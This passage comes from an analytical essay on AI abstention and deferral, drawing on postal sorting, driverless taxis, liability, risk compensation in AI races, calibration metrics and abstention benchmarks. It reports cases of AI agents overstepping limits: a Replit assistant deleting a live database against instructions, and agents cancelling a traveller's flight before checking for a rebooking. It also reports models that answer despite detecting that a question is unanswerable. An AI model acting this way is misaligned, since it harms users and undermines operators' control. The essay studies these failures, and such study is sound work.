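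The machines' read rate for handwritten addresses reached 23 per cent after new software went into use nationwide in 1997, according to Mailing Systems Technology's *Becoming More Clear*. It rose to 52 per cent by 1998, and the Postal Service met its 2000 goal of 70 per cent. The suppliers had proposed a contract that would give them a share of the savings, so they would earn more as the machines deferred less. By 1999 the keyers' work was shrinking so fast that the service could no longer rely on voluntary departures to reduce staff, one of its vice presidents explained in Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999).

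Today the machines can read about 99 per cent of addresses. A single centre remains, in Salt Lake City, where more than 730 employees handle about 2.3 million images a day, or roughly 840 million a year. That is 96 per cent fewer than in 1997. USPS attributes the other centres' closures to both better recognition and a decline in handwritten letters.

The postal case is weaker evidence of causation than the cheque case. No published buying standard shows that the Postal Service would have rejected automatic sorting without remote keying, and it might have automated the legible mail and sorted the rest by hand. That would also have been deferral, but more expensive. Because the machines failed on more than half of the addresses, any automated line needed some way to pass letters to people. Remote keying clearly lowered kₕ by letting a person fix an address on a screen without taking the letter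 off the line.

### Driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless cars employ people to advise the cars remotely when something unusual happens, such as a blocked road or an odd arrangement of traffic cones. Waymo, which operates the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had about 70 of these advisers on duty at any time in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Its 3,000 vehicles were providing more than 400,000 rides a week.

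These figures imply roughly 1.8 minutes of human work per ride, since seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that costs about 88 cents. A human taxi driver works for the whole ride and the drive to the next passenger. By this measure Waymo has automated nearly all of the driving labour, although it also employs mechanics, cleaners and other support staff.

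Waymo expects the human share to fall further. In a letter published by the office of Edward J. Markey, a US senator who investigated remote assistance, the company wrote that its cars now make fewer requests per mile and that staffing will change accordingly, but it gave no numbers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, also from Markey's office, criticizes all seven companies he questioned for refusing to reveal how often people help their cars. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the deferred share.

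Motional, another of the seven, did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent in 2026. It attributes the drop to better lane-changing and other avoidance manoeuvres. This suggests that these obstacles now prompt fewer requests, but the percentages don't show how much the total has fallen.

Many of self-driving cars' requests for human help are not strictly abstentions. Waymo's cars may request advice even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. They can also reject the agent's advice. A Motional car behaves more like a selective predictor, since in an ambiguous situation it typically makes a controlled stop and then requests help.

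The insurer relies on its staff to keep its error rate within an acceptable limit, but Waymo does not rely on its remote agents to do the same for its crash rate. Waymo says that the onboard system handles all braking and evasive action, and that requests to the agents are not meant to help with collisions in real time. The agents mainly help cars that are stuck or facing something ambiguous, and they can make a situation worse. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

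Deferral seems to be part of a workable driverless taxi service. All seven companies use remote assistance, which suggests that none has found a practical way to do without it. Without this help, someone would have to drive out to each stranded car, and a company with thousands of cars would need many people to do this. But the evidence doesn't show how much deferral contributed to the growth of these services, because no company has published a comparison with a fleet that has no remote agents, and the driving system improved over the same years.

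Requests for help probably don't limit Waymo's growth now. Understanding Robots' *How Waymo plans to grow its fleet and stay ahead of Tesla* identifies the supply of vehicles as the biggest obstacle to the company's expansion and eventual profit. Waymo's earlier cars reportedly cost around $150,000 each, and US tariffs of 102.5 per cent apply to the Chinese-made model that followed. Halving the requests for help would save at most 44 cents a ride on the earlier estimate, which is little compared with the cost of the car.

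### When people check everything

Coding assistants are the most obvious example of automation that spread without reliable abstention. Programmers adopted them widely even though the assistants often produced faulty code with no warning. They could do this because they read, ran and tested the code before relying on it.

Deferral can save time even when an assistant is already useful without it. Suppose a function takes a programmer 60 minutes to write and 15 minutes to check, and the assistant gets it wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the assistant never abstains, and the programmer checks every function and rewrites the faulty ones, the average time is 15 + 0.30 × 60 = 33 minutes, so the assistant still saves almost half the time. If it could flag exactly the functions it had got wrong, the programmer could skip the checking and rewrite only those, and the average would fall to 18 minutes.

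When checking an answer takes as long as producing it, a model that needs checking every time saves little or no work. For example, a radiologist who has to confirm that an X-ray shows no pneumonia must look at the whole image again. Insurance claims and cheques are somewhat similar. Abstention should therefore matter most for automation where answers are slow to verify, and least where a quick test exposes mistakes. Software can move from the second category to the first when an assistant writes more code than its users have time to read, because they then need some way to decide which parts to check.

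*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that unreliability was the most frequently mentioned concern in a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic. The concern covered invented facts, other inaccuracies and the burden of checking. It doesn't necessarily stop people from using AI, since somebody who complains about checking an AI's answers is probably using it.

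Rabanser and colleagues also tested the reliability of 15 models on two benchmarks, including whether an agent behaves the same way each time and whether its confidence predicts its success. Reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy had risen much more. The researchers note that agents still moved quickly from research prototypes into work such as modifying code and managing databases. This suggests that companies were not waiting for reliability before deploying them.

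Some of those deployments went badly. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These failures show that organisations will sometimes deploy a system that cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong. Better abstention would have prevented harm in these cases without being the reason the organisations automated, which fits the pure-safety view. The failures may also have made other organisations more cautious, but a list of incidents doesn't include projects that never started.

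### Law and liability

Even a very good confidence score may free little work if mistakes are expensive. Suppose a wrong decision costs an organisation L, in compensation, fines and lost business, and leave the reviewers' own mistakes aside. Under Chow's rule, with the cost of abstention set at kₕ / L, the organisation should automate a case only when the machine's chance of being right, p, is high enough:

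p ≥ 1 − kₕ / L

If a review costs $10 and an error costs $200, the confidence threshold for automating a case is 0.95. If a court ruling raises the cost of an error to $1,000, the threshold rises to 0.99, and every case with a score between the two goes back to a person. Coverage can fall sharply even though the model has not changed. Abstention still matters when liability is high, because a higher threshold makes the organisation more dependent on a score that can pick out the few cases that are almost certainly right.

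Sometimes an AI system needs special legal permission to make a decision. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the health company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls this a significant departure from the usual state controls on medical practice. Doctronic could legally issue renewals because it had signed a regulatory mitigation agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce (2026). The 12-month agreement grants limited relief from those controls.

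The pilot's human review differs from deferral. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system can prescribe that class on its own, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10 per cent. These rules pick cases by order or by chance, so a doubtful renewal is no more likely to reach a reviewer than an easy one. The reviews help the state find out whether the system works, and the random checks can also catch confident errors, which a confidence threshold would miss.

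Utah also limited the kind of work the system may do. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the aim as automating routine renewals that follow established guidelines, to reduce clinicians' workload. Choosing an easy type of case in advance is a cruder way to keep hard cases from the system. It needs no confidence score, but it can't catch a request that only looks routine.

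The main obstacle to the pilot was getting permission, and it may be again. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. A dependable record of deferring the right patients might help persuade such a board. But the pilot went ahead because the state had relaxed its rules, so it is at most weak evidence that abstention leads to automation.

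Regulators can also set the human share directly. China long required about one remote operator for every three driverless vehicles, according to Human Progress, a website about improvements in living standards. The reasons included traffic safety and the possible loss of taxi drivers' jobs. The requirement has since loosened. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 operators on duty if all 3,000 of its cars were on the road. Each ride would then take about 25 minutes of an operator's time instead of 1.8. Under such a rule, a company would have to employ the same number of operators even if it halved its cars' requests for help.

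## When wider use cancels the gain in safety

Deferral can make each decision less harmful and also lead organisations to hand over more decisions. Whether it lowers harm overall depends on which effect is larger. The simplest way to compare them is to write

total harm = number of decisions × harm per decision

Say a better selection rule cuts harm per decision by a fraction r (here the size of the improvement, not the selective risk), and the number of decisions then grows by a fraction g. Total harm is now (1 + g)(1 − r) times what it was, so it has fallen only if

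g < r / (1 − r)

In the 10,000-case example, deferral cut errors from 1,000 to 360, so r is 0.64. Use would have to grow by about 178 per cent to cancel the gain, because the system would then handle about 27,800 cases and produce 1,000 errors again.

The larger the cut in harm per decision, the more use must grow to cancel it. Growth of 11 per cent cancels a 10 per cent cut, but a 90 per cent cut requires growth of 900 per cent. Small cuts can add up to a large one. Ten successive cuts of 10 per cent reduce harm per decision by 65 per cent, and growth cancels them only if use rises by 11 per cent after each cut.

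The dual-use view therefore depends less on the size of any one improvement than on how strongly use responds to it. Economists call this responsiveness elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, halving the harm per decision doubles use, so total harm stays the same. Better abstention reduces total harm if the elasticity is below 1 and increases it if the elasticity is above 1.

### What the machine replaces

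This condition counts only the errors of the automated process. An insurer that automated no claims until it had a confidence score starts with no AI errors, so that number is bound to rise. But its staff were already making mistakes on the same claims.

An agency might handle 40,000 cases a year. A model decides 10,000 of them alone and gets 10 per cent wrong, while people decide the other 30,000 and get 5 per cent wrong, which makes 2,500 errors. The agency then adds deferral, which cuts the automated process's error rate to 3.6 per cent, and sends all 40,000 cases through that process. Errors from the automated process rise from 1,000 to 1,440 because its use has grown by 300 per cent, well past the break-even point, but the agency's total errors fall from 2,500 to 1,440.

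Not every new decision replaces a human one. When decisions become cheap, an insurer may recheck old claims that nobody would have reopened. Let e₀ and e₁ be the error rates of the automated process before and after the improvement, h the error rate of the people it replaces, and s the share of new decisions that people would otherwise have made. Total errors fall if

g < (e₀ − e₁) / (e₁ − s · h)

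If e₁ is no larger than s · h, total errors fall however much use grows. With the agency's error rates, that happens when at least 72 per cent of the new decisions replace human ones. If half of them do, use would have to grow by 582 per cent to cancel the gain. If none do, the limit is 178 per cent again. Even that limit may be too strict, since an error on a case that nobody would have decided isn't always harmful. A patient whose disease the system misses is no worse off than without the scan, unless the result persuades them to ignore their symptoms.

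The correction is less favourable if reviewers get 10 per cent of the deferred cases wrong. The automated process then has an error rate of 5.1 per cent and adds one error for every 1,000 human decisions it replaces. An agency that used to run the model unattended has saved 490 errors on its first 10,000 cases, and would have to automate 490,000 new cases before the added errors cancelled that saving, but an agency that had never automated has no saving to offset them.

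Error rates may also rise as use spreads. The first hospitals to adopt a system are probably those whose patients and equipment suit it. If the system has an error rate of 8 per cent at later hospitals, where staff had a rate of 5 per cent, total errors rise with each new hospital, even though the developer has changed nothing.

### Harms that the arithmetic misses

Both conditions assume that errors are separate, equally bad and unaffected by the number of users. Hendrycks and Mazeika break a risk down into the danger itself, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their ability to cope afterwards. Wider use increases exposure and can also worsen the other three factors.

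Wider use can cancel the gain in safety partly because many systems can fail together. If 100 hospitals use the same model, a faulty update can produce the same mistake in all of them on the same day, whereas one radiologist's bad habit affects only one hospital. The formula counts 1,000 extra errors the same whether they are spread over a year or happen in one weekend, but the hospitals may not have enough staff to recheck everything at once. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more broadly that rare failures can accumulate and amplify across a society, and that agents trained to be aligned can still produce harmful results collectively. Shared technology may also lead firms to deploy earlier. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms are more likely to race to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike.

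People can also lose the skill that deferral relies on. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "enfeeblement" for the loss of know-how that occurs when people delegate a growing number of important functions to machines. They are writing about humanity as a whole, but the same loss could happen in a radiology department. If the staff's error rate on the 3,000 deferred cases rises from 5 to 15 per cent, total errors rise from 360 to 660, and the break-even growth falls from 178 to 52 per cent. Skills fade slowly, so a trial lasting a few months would not detect the rise in errors.

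Reviewing only hard cases is a different job, even for reviewers who keep their skills. A radiologist who reads every scan sees hundreds of healthy lungs and has a rough sense of how common each disease is. A disease may be much more or less common in a queue of doubtful scans, which also has few clear cases for comparison. The queue also grows with use, from 3,000 deferred cases to about 8,300 at the break-even point. If the hospital hires no more reviewers, each case gets about a third as much time. Hendrycks and Mazeika list alarm fatigue, in which operators start to ignore warnings, among the risks of running an AI system.

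An average can hide rare, severe errors. Deferral does not catch the model's confident mistakes, so r is close to zero for them and almost any growth in use increases their number. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is a confident mistake that kills somebody. If use grows by 178 per cent, the total number of errors returns to its level before deferral, but deaths nearly triple. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend counting reliability in "nines", so that 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. Each additional nine cuts failures tenfold, and use would have to grow tenfold to cancel it. They argue that no number of nines is enough for existential risks, because even one failure would be too many.

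The formula also leaves out the harm that correct decisions can do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from engineering disasters, warns that people easily confuse better performance with better safety. A system that makes fewer mistakes in classifying objects can also make surveillance more effective.

### Why use might respond to safety

People often take more risk when something becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) gives the standard example, economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell's AI example is training on human feedback, which makes models more reliable and so may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. The same reasoning extends to abstention, though Trammell does not discuss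 it.

In Trammell's model, outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and a single developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is, how widely it deploys it, or both. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer gets C + k if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one, so k is the value of having no AI compared with suffering the catastrophe. The developer chooses C to maximise

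e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment if S is less than k. When k is 0, doubling the safety work doubles use, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 63 per cent. When k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, more safety work raises the chance of catastrophe. With k = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 halves the danger per unit of use, so the break-even growth in use is 100 per cent. But the developer triples C, from 1 to 3, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 39 to 53 per cent.

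This result depends on the developer always having something to gain from more use. If C cannot go above 3, safety work beyond S = 4 no longer leads the developer to raise C, and by S = 10 the chance of catastrophe falls to 26 per cent. Total risk therefore rises at first and then falls as safety work increases. Trammell compares this to aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight.

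Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this pattern the "dangerous valley problem" in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. The AI researcher David Krueger calls it the "ditch of danger" in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, because nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better one is useful enough to deploy and still imperfect.

Many of the jobs for which organisations use abstention involve a limited amount of work. An insurer that receives 10,000 claims a month, for example, can't automate more than 10,000. Risk compensation should therefore be strongest when abstention first makes it possible to automate a kind of work, and weakest when nearly all of that work is already automated.

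Trammell expects safety work to backfire when both not deploying is better than the catastrophe and current use is far below what people would choose if safety were no concern. A commenter on the essay objected that AI developers hold back very little now, so safety work has little restraint to remove. Trammell largely agreed, but thought this could change once developers can build systems that offer enormous benefits at a large risk.

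### Risk compensation in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to use a safety gain to pursue more powerful systems, since a rival may do so first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or in some cases deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but a greater risk of causing a disaster that would hurt both states. The paper examines the safest equilibrium, meaning the safest outcome in which neither state gains by changing its strategy.

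In one of their examples, the rivals are only mildly hostile, and losing the race is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. Evenly matched rivals use the weaker version, which carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, if the powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing one each time a state deploys it. If safety research brings the risk of the powerful version just below 20 per cent, they switch to it. Below about 17 per cent, even a state that has fallen behind deploys the most powerful version it has.

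Under the model's settings, the switch raises the overall chance of disaster for evenly matched rivals from about 9 to about 21 per cent. Researchers would have to cut the risk of the powerful version to about 8 per cent to make the race as safe as it was when both sides were afraid to use it.

Stafford and colleagues proved that better safety can raise total risk in this way when the weaker version has little risk of disaster and a moderate chance of success. More generally, safety work backfires if fear of disaster is holding people back and the improvement removes that fear without making what they do next safe. This is less likely between bitter rivals, who will deploy the powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer usually helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share partial safety advances until these would substantially reduce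 the risk, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

Later work by an overlapping group is less pessimistic. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model that Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others developed of the trade-off between safety and performance. In this model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but it rarely raises total risk. This happens only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and the winner of the race depends on performance in a particular way, a combination that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice. If companies care so little about safety that they already push performance as far as they can, safety improvements always reduce risk.

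The kind of safety improvement may also matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time is the same however far ahead that firm gets. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the risk is above 1, the firms can sustain a pace that matches safety research, and endless racing is not an equilibrium. If the risk is below 0.5, they cannot sustain that pace. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is possible. A measure that cuts the risk from 1.2 to 0.4 can therefore turn a safe pace into a race that eventually ends in disaster.

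Faster safety research instead lowers both thresholds, because firms that stay within safe limits give up less growth. Abstention could weaken the reason for restraint if it only makes premature deployment less dangerous, or it could let firms advance faster without running the risk if it makes more capable systems safe to use.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative scenario in which three racing companies face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each company to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers that chance to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on how much they spend on capability research lowers it to 4.1 per cent. Safety work still helps when companies are already racing, but much less than slowing down would. The 75 per cent is an assumption, so the comparison is more informative than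 the individual figures.

Regulators can limit compensation by setting safety standards, but the effect depends on who has to meet them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which weak standards can backfire if they apply only to the specialists who adapt general-purpose AI for particular uses. In that model, suitable standards for both the specialists and the original developers improve safety and performance. A weak rule that required hospitals to add deferral, but placed no requirements on the company that built the AI, could backfire in the same way.

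### False confidence

Risk compensation can occur even when a developer knows exactly how much safer a system has become and uses it more as a result. A separate objection is that safety work creates a false sense of security, leading people to deploy systems earlier than they would if they understood the danger.

Hendrycks and Mazeika replied briefly to this objection in 2022. They wrote that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, and gave the example of Google Brain, a Google research group that had no safety research team. They added that the field should guard against a false sense of security in future, as other industries do. This reply mostly postpones the problem, and the situation has since changed. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies, including Google, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord won't slow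 the race because it sets no limit on speed. If the public takes the audits as proof that development is safe, the audits could produce the false confidence that Hendrycks and Mazeika warned about.

Wider use may be especially likely to cancel the safety gain from abstention, because users can see the system abstain. A manager who watches a system pass 30 cases in 100 to a person may conclude that the other 70 are safe. Suppose a new selection rule cuts harm per decision by 30 per cent, but managers believe the cut is 64 per cent and double their use of the system. They expect total harm to fall by 28 per cent, but it rises by 40 per cent.

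Trammell shows that a developer who always believes a system is twice as safe as it is will take too much risk, but that this mistake doesn't change whether additional safety work helps or backfires. Overestimating the effect of additional safety work, however, does make compensation worse. Suppose k is 0 in the model, and the developer thinks doubling safety work cuts the danger to a quarter when it only halves it. Raising S from 1 to 2 then quadruples use, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 63 to 86 per cent.

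A fairly direct remedy for false confidence is to measure the error rate on accepted cases in each new setting and publish it. This would not stop people who understand the risk and choose to take it.

### What it would take to measure the growth in use

Estimating g would require comparing organisations that use the same model with and without better abstention. A software company could do this by giving the feature to a random half of its customers. For both halves, the researcher would need to know how many cases went through the system before and after, who would otherwise have decided the new ones, and how many errors occurred on accepted and deferred cases. If harm per decision fell by 20 per cent and use grew by 10 per cent relative to the other customers, the elasticity would be about 0.4, and total harm would be 1.10 × 0.80, or 88 per cent of its earlier level.

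The model would have to stay the same during the experiment, because a more accurate one would also attract more use. The experiment would also have to last a long time. Trammell points out that people respond to safety improvements with a lag, so a researcher who sees no change a month after publishing a paper has learned little. Even a long experiment would miss any stronger AI that the extra revenue paid for.

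Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for abstention. Trammell asked readers for estimates of risk compensation in areas that bear on existential risk, and cited none. Benchmarks such as READY measure how many cases a system could handle within an error limit, but not how many an organisation gives it. The nearest behavioural evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers varied the maximum private risk across three groups and found that falling behind drove people towards unsafe choices. This helps explain why competitors take risks, but it doesn't give a value for g.

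Evidence from outside AI suggests that whether wider use cancels a gain in safety depends on the setting. According to Trammell, the case for a large compensation effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where driving slightly faster can win a race. In most fields, safety measures still seem to improve safety somewhat. An elasticity below 1 is therefore a reasonable first guess for routine automation, such as processing insurance claims. That guess is much weaker for companies racing to build the most powerful AI, because their situation is more like that of the racing drivers.

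## Whether skill at abstaining is separate from general capability

If models learn to abstain well simply by becoming more capable, a grant for abstention research would fund an improvement that would have happened anyway. The surest way to raise an abstention score would then be to build a more capable model, which the developer could present as progress in safety. If abstention does not improve with general capability, researchers have to work on it directly. They can investigate whether it does by checking across many models whether the more capable ones abstain better, but the answer depends heavily on how they measure abstention.

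### The rank-correlation test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran this kind of comparison on benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of safety. They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the test results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation, and a model's position along it is its capability score.

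Next they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, 0 means no relation and −100 per cent means the reverse order. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure measures little beyond general capability. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 per cent as low. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2 per cent with capability. For a test of sycophancy, or repeating whatever answer the user prefers, the figure was −66.8 per cent, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

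A high correlation between a property and general capability means that stronger models tend to have more of the property, so you can't tell from a rising score whether a developer has improved safety in particular. The correlation doesn't prove that work on the property makes models stronger. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave such properties to ordinary progress and work on problems that will persist as models grow.

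For calibration, Ren and colleagues correlated two measures with accuracy instead of the capability score. They used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for language models and ImageNet for vision models. Root-mean-square calibration error compares each level of confidence with how often the model is right at that level. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both, so they reversed the scales before correlating them with accuracy.

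| Correlation with accuracy | Language models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |

Researchers use both to measure calibration. Calibration looks like a separate safety property when measured the first way, but much the same thing as accuracy when measured the second way.

### Taking the Brier score apart

Let c be the confidence that a model attaches to an answer, and q the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Ren and colleagues split the Brier score into two terms:

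Brier score = E[(q − c)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

The first term is the calibration error, and its square root is the root-mean-square measure. The second, the refinement term, is small when q is close to 0 or 1. A very accurate model has q close to 1 almost everywhere, so its refinement term is small.

The model from the first section gets 70 per cent of its answers right and gives every answer 70 per cent confidence, so its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A stronger model that gets 90 per cent right and gives every answer 90 per cent confidence scores 0.09. That is less than half the first score, though both models are perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, since accuracy then stays about the same.

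But the refinement term also contains something that abstention needs. If A is the model's overall accuracy, the term equals

E[q(1 − q)] = A(1 − A) − Var(q)

where Var(q) is the variance of q across the model's answers. The first part depends only on accuracy. The second is large when the model is nearly always right at some confidence levels and nearly always wrong at others, so it reflects discrimination.

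The first section's other model gives 99 per cent confidence to each right answer and 95 per cent to each wrong one. Because this separates the two perfectly, its refinement term is zero and it can abstain usefully, unlike the model that puts 70 per cent on everything. But it is so badly calibrated that its Brier score is worse, at 0.27 compared with 0.21. Its root-mean-square calibration error is 0.52, while the 70 per cent model's is 0.

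Ren and colleagues recommend the root-mean-square measure because it leaves out the refinement term and therefore the direct effect of accuracy. It also leaves out discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their low correlations therefore show that calibration is fairly separate from accuracy, but they don't show whether discrimination is. For abstention, discrimination matters more than calibration, which rescaling can often repair.

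### Measures of selective prediction

Researchers often summarise a selective predictor's performance by the area under its risk-coverage curve, or AURC. The curve plots selective risk against coverage, and the area is the average risk across all coverage levels, so lower is better. Ren and colleagues' reasoning extends to this measure, though they did not test it.

Let e be the model's error rate when it answers everything. If its confidence scores are random, answering fewer cases leaves the selective risk unchanged on average, and the area is simply e. If the scores rank every right answer above every wrong one, the selective risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 1 − e and then climbs to e. In that case the area is

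e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Both areas shrink as e falls, so a more accurate model gets a better AURC even if its ranking is no better. A model that gets 97 per cent right and assigns confidence at random has an area of 0.03. That beats the 0.05 of a model that gets 70 per cent right and ranks its answers perfectly.

One correction, excess AURC, subtracts the best area that a model of the same accuracy could achieve. This puts the perfect ranker first, but it still favours accurate models, because a random ranking adds less to the area when there are few errors to misplace. Dividing the excess by the gap between the random and ideal areas removes that advantage, giving 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the accuracy. AUROC, the discrimination score in the READY comparison of clinical auditing systems, also depends only on the ranking.

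| | 97% right, random confidence | 70% right, random confidence | 70% right, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Normalised excess (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

AUROC counts every wrongly ordered pair of answers equally, while the normalised area gives most weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, because the system makes those mistakes at almost every level of coverage. An organisation that fears confident errors might therefore prefer the normalised area.

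Researchers who compare models by AURC will probably find that abstention improves with capability, because accuracy does, while those who use AUROC may find no such trend, as in the READY evaluation. AURC is still useful to a hospital choosing a system, since the hospital wants fewer mistakes, whether through better answers or better ranking. A funder who wants to know what abstention research adds needs a measure that separates accuracy from ranking. Alternatively, researchers could hold the model fixed and compare only the confidence scores, but Ren and colleagues think such norms are weak because later researchers tend to ignore them once a benchmark becomes popular.

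### Confidence in newer agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, so their results give some idea of the trend since *Safetywashing*. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

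Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for calibration on purpose, but can't confirm this because the companies keep their methods secret.

The discrimination results on the airline tasks are not very reliable. An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of the 26 tasks fails only about five, so its score depends on how it rated those few, even though each task was run five times.

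Rabanser and colleagues also report a single reliability score. A third of it is the Brier score, so accuracy gains alone should have raised it. It rose only slightly, so the evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy is somewhat stronger than they claim.

### Questions with no answer

Some benchmarks test whether a model declines when it should, without using confidence scores. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, mixed with others that do. In one example, a dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without saying what the dog weighs. Other questions rest on false premises, treat opinions as facts, or concern events after the model's training. Another AI system judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with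 human labels on 88 per cent of a sample.

Model size made almost no difference to how well models abstained. Meta's Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Accuracy did not reliably predict abstention either. More accurate models abstained better on maths problems with missing information, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models more accurate, but they abstained 24 per cent less well, on average, than the versions without it.

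The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model can raise its recall just by abstaining more often, so low recall may reflect a tendency to answer rather than an inability to recognize unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models did abstain, they were usually right to, which fits a tendency to answer too readily. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) gives more direct evidence, reporting that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but respond without abstaining. General capability may therefore provide much of the information needed to abstain, while training determines whether the model uses it.

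The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old. They include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nobody seems to have rerun the full benchmark on the frontier models of late 2026. The newer tests cover smaller models or narrower tasks, and mostly agree with it:

- Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models had a much larger gap between answering and abstaining. They also abstained less well than 83 human participants, even though the prompt had warned them that information might be missing. They had usually identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on.
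- In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), scores on *AbstentionBench* moved only a few points between models of 4 and 32 billion parameters. Even that small rise is hard to interpret, because correct answers to the answerable questions enter the score, so better maths can raise it.
- Yeke and colleagues found that size barely mattered within the GPT-5.4 family on instructions for robots, and that more reasoning effort made the models abstain less.

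By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than their non-reasoning counterparts. But they mostly measured consistency, robustness and confidence on tasks that an agent could complete. A model may improve on those measures and still attempt tasks that have no solution.

### Agents that should stop

An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one should check that the seat is available before cancelling. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed leading models in *AGENTABSTAIN* cancelling first and reporting the problem only after they found no suitable seat, which left the traveller without a flight.

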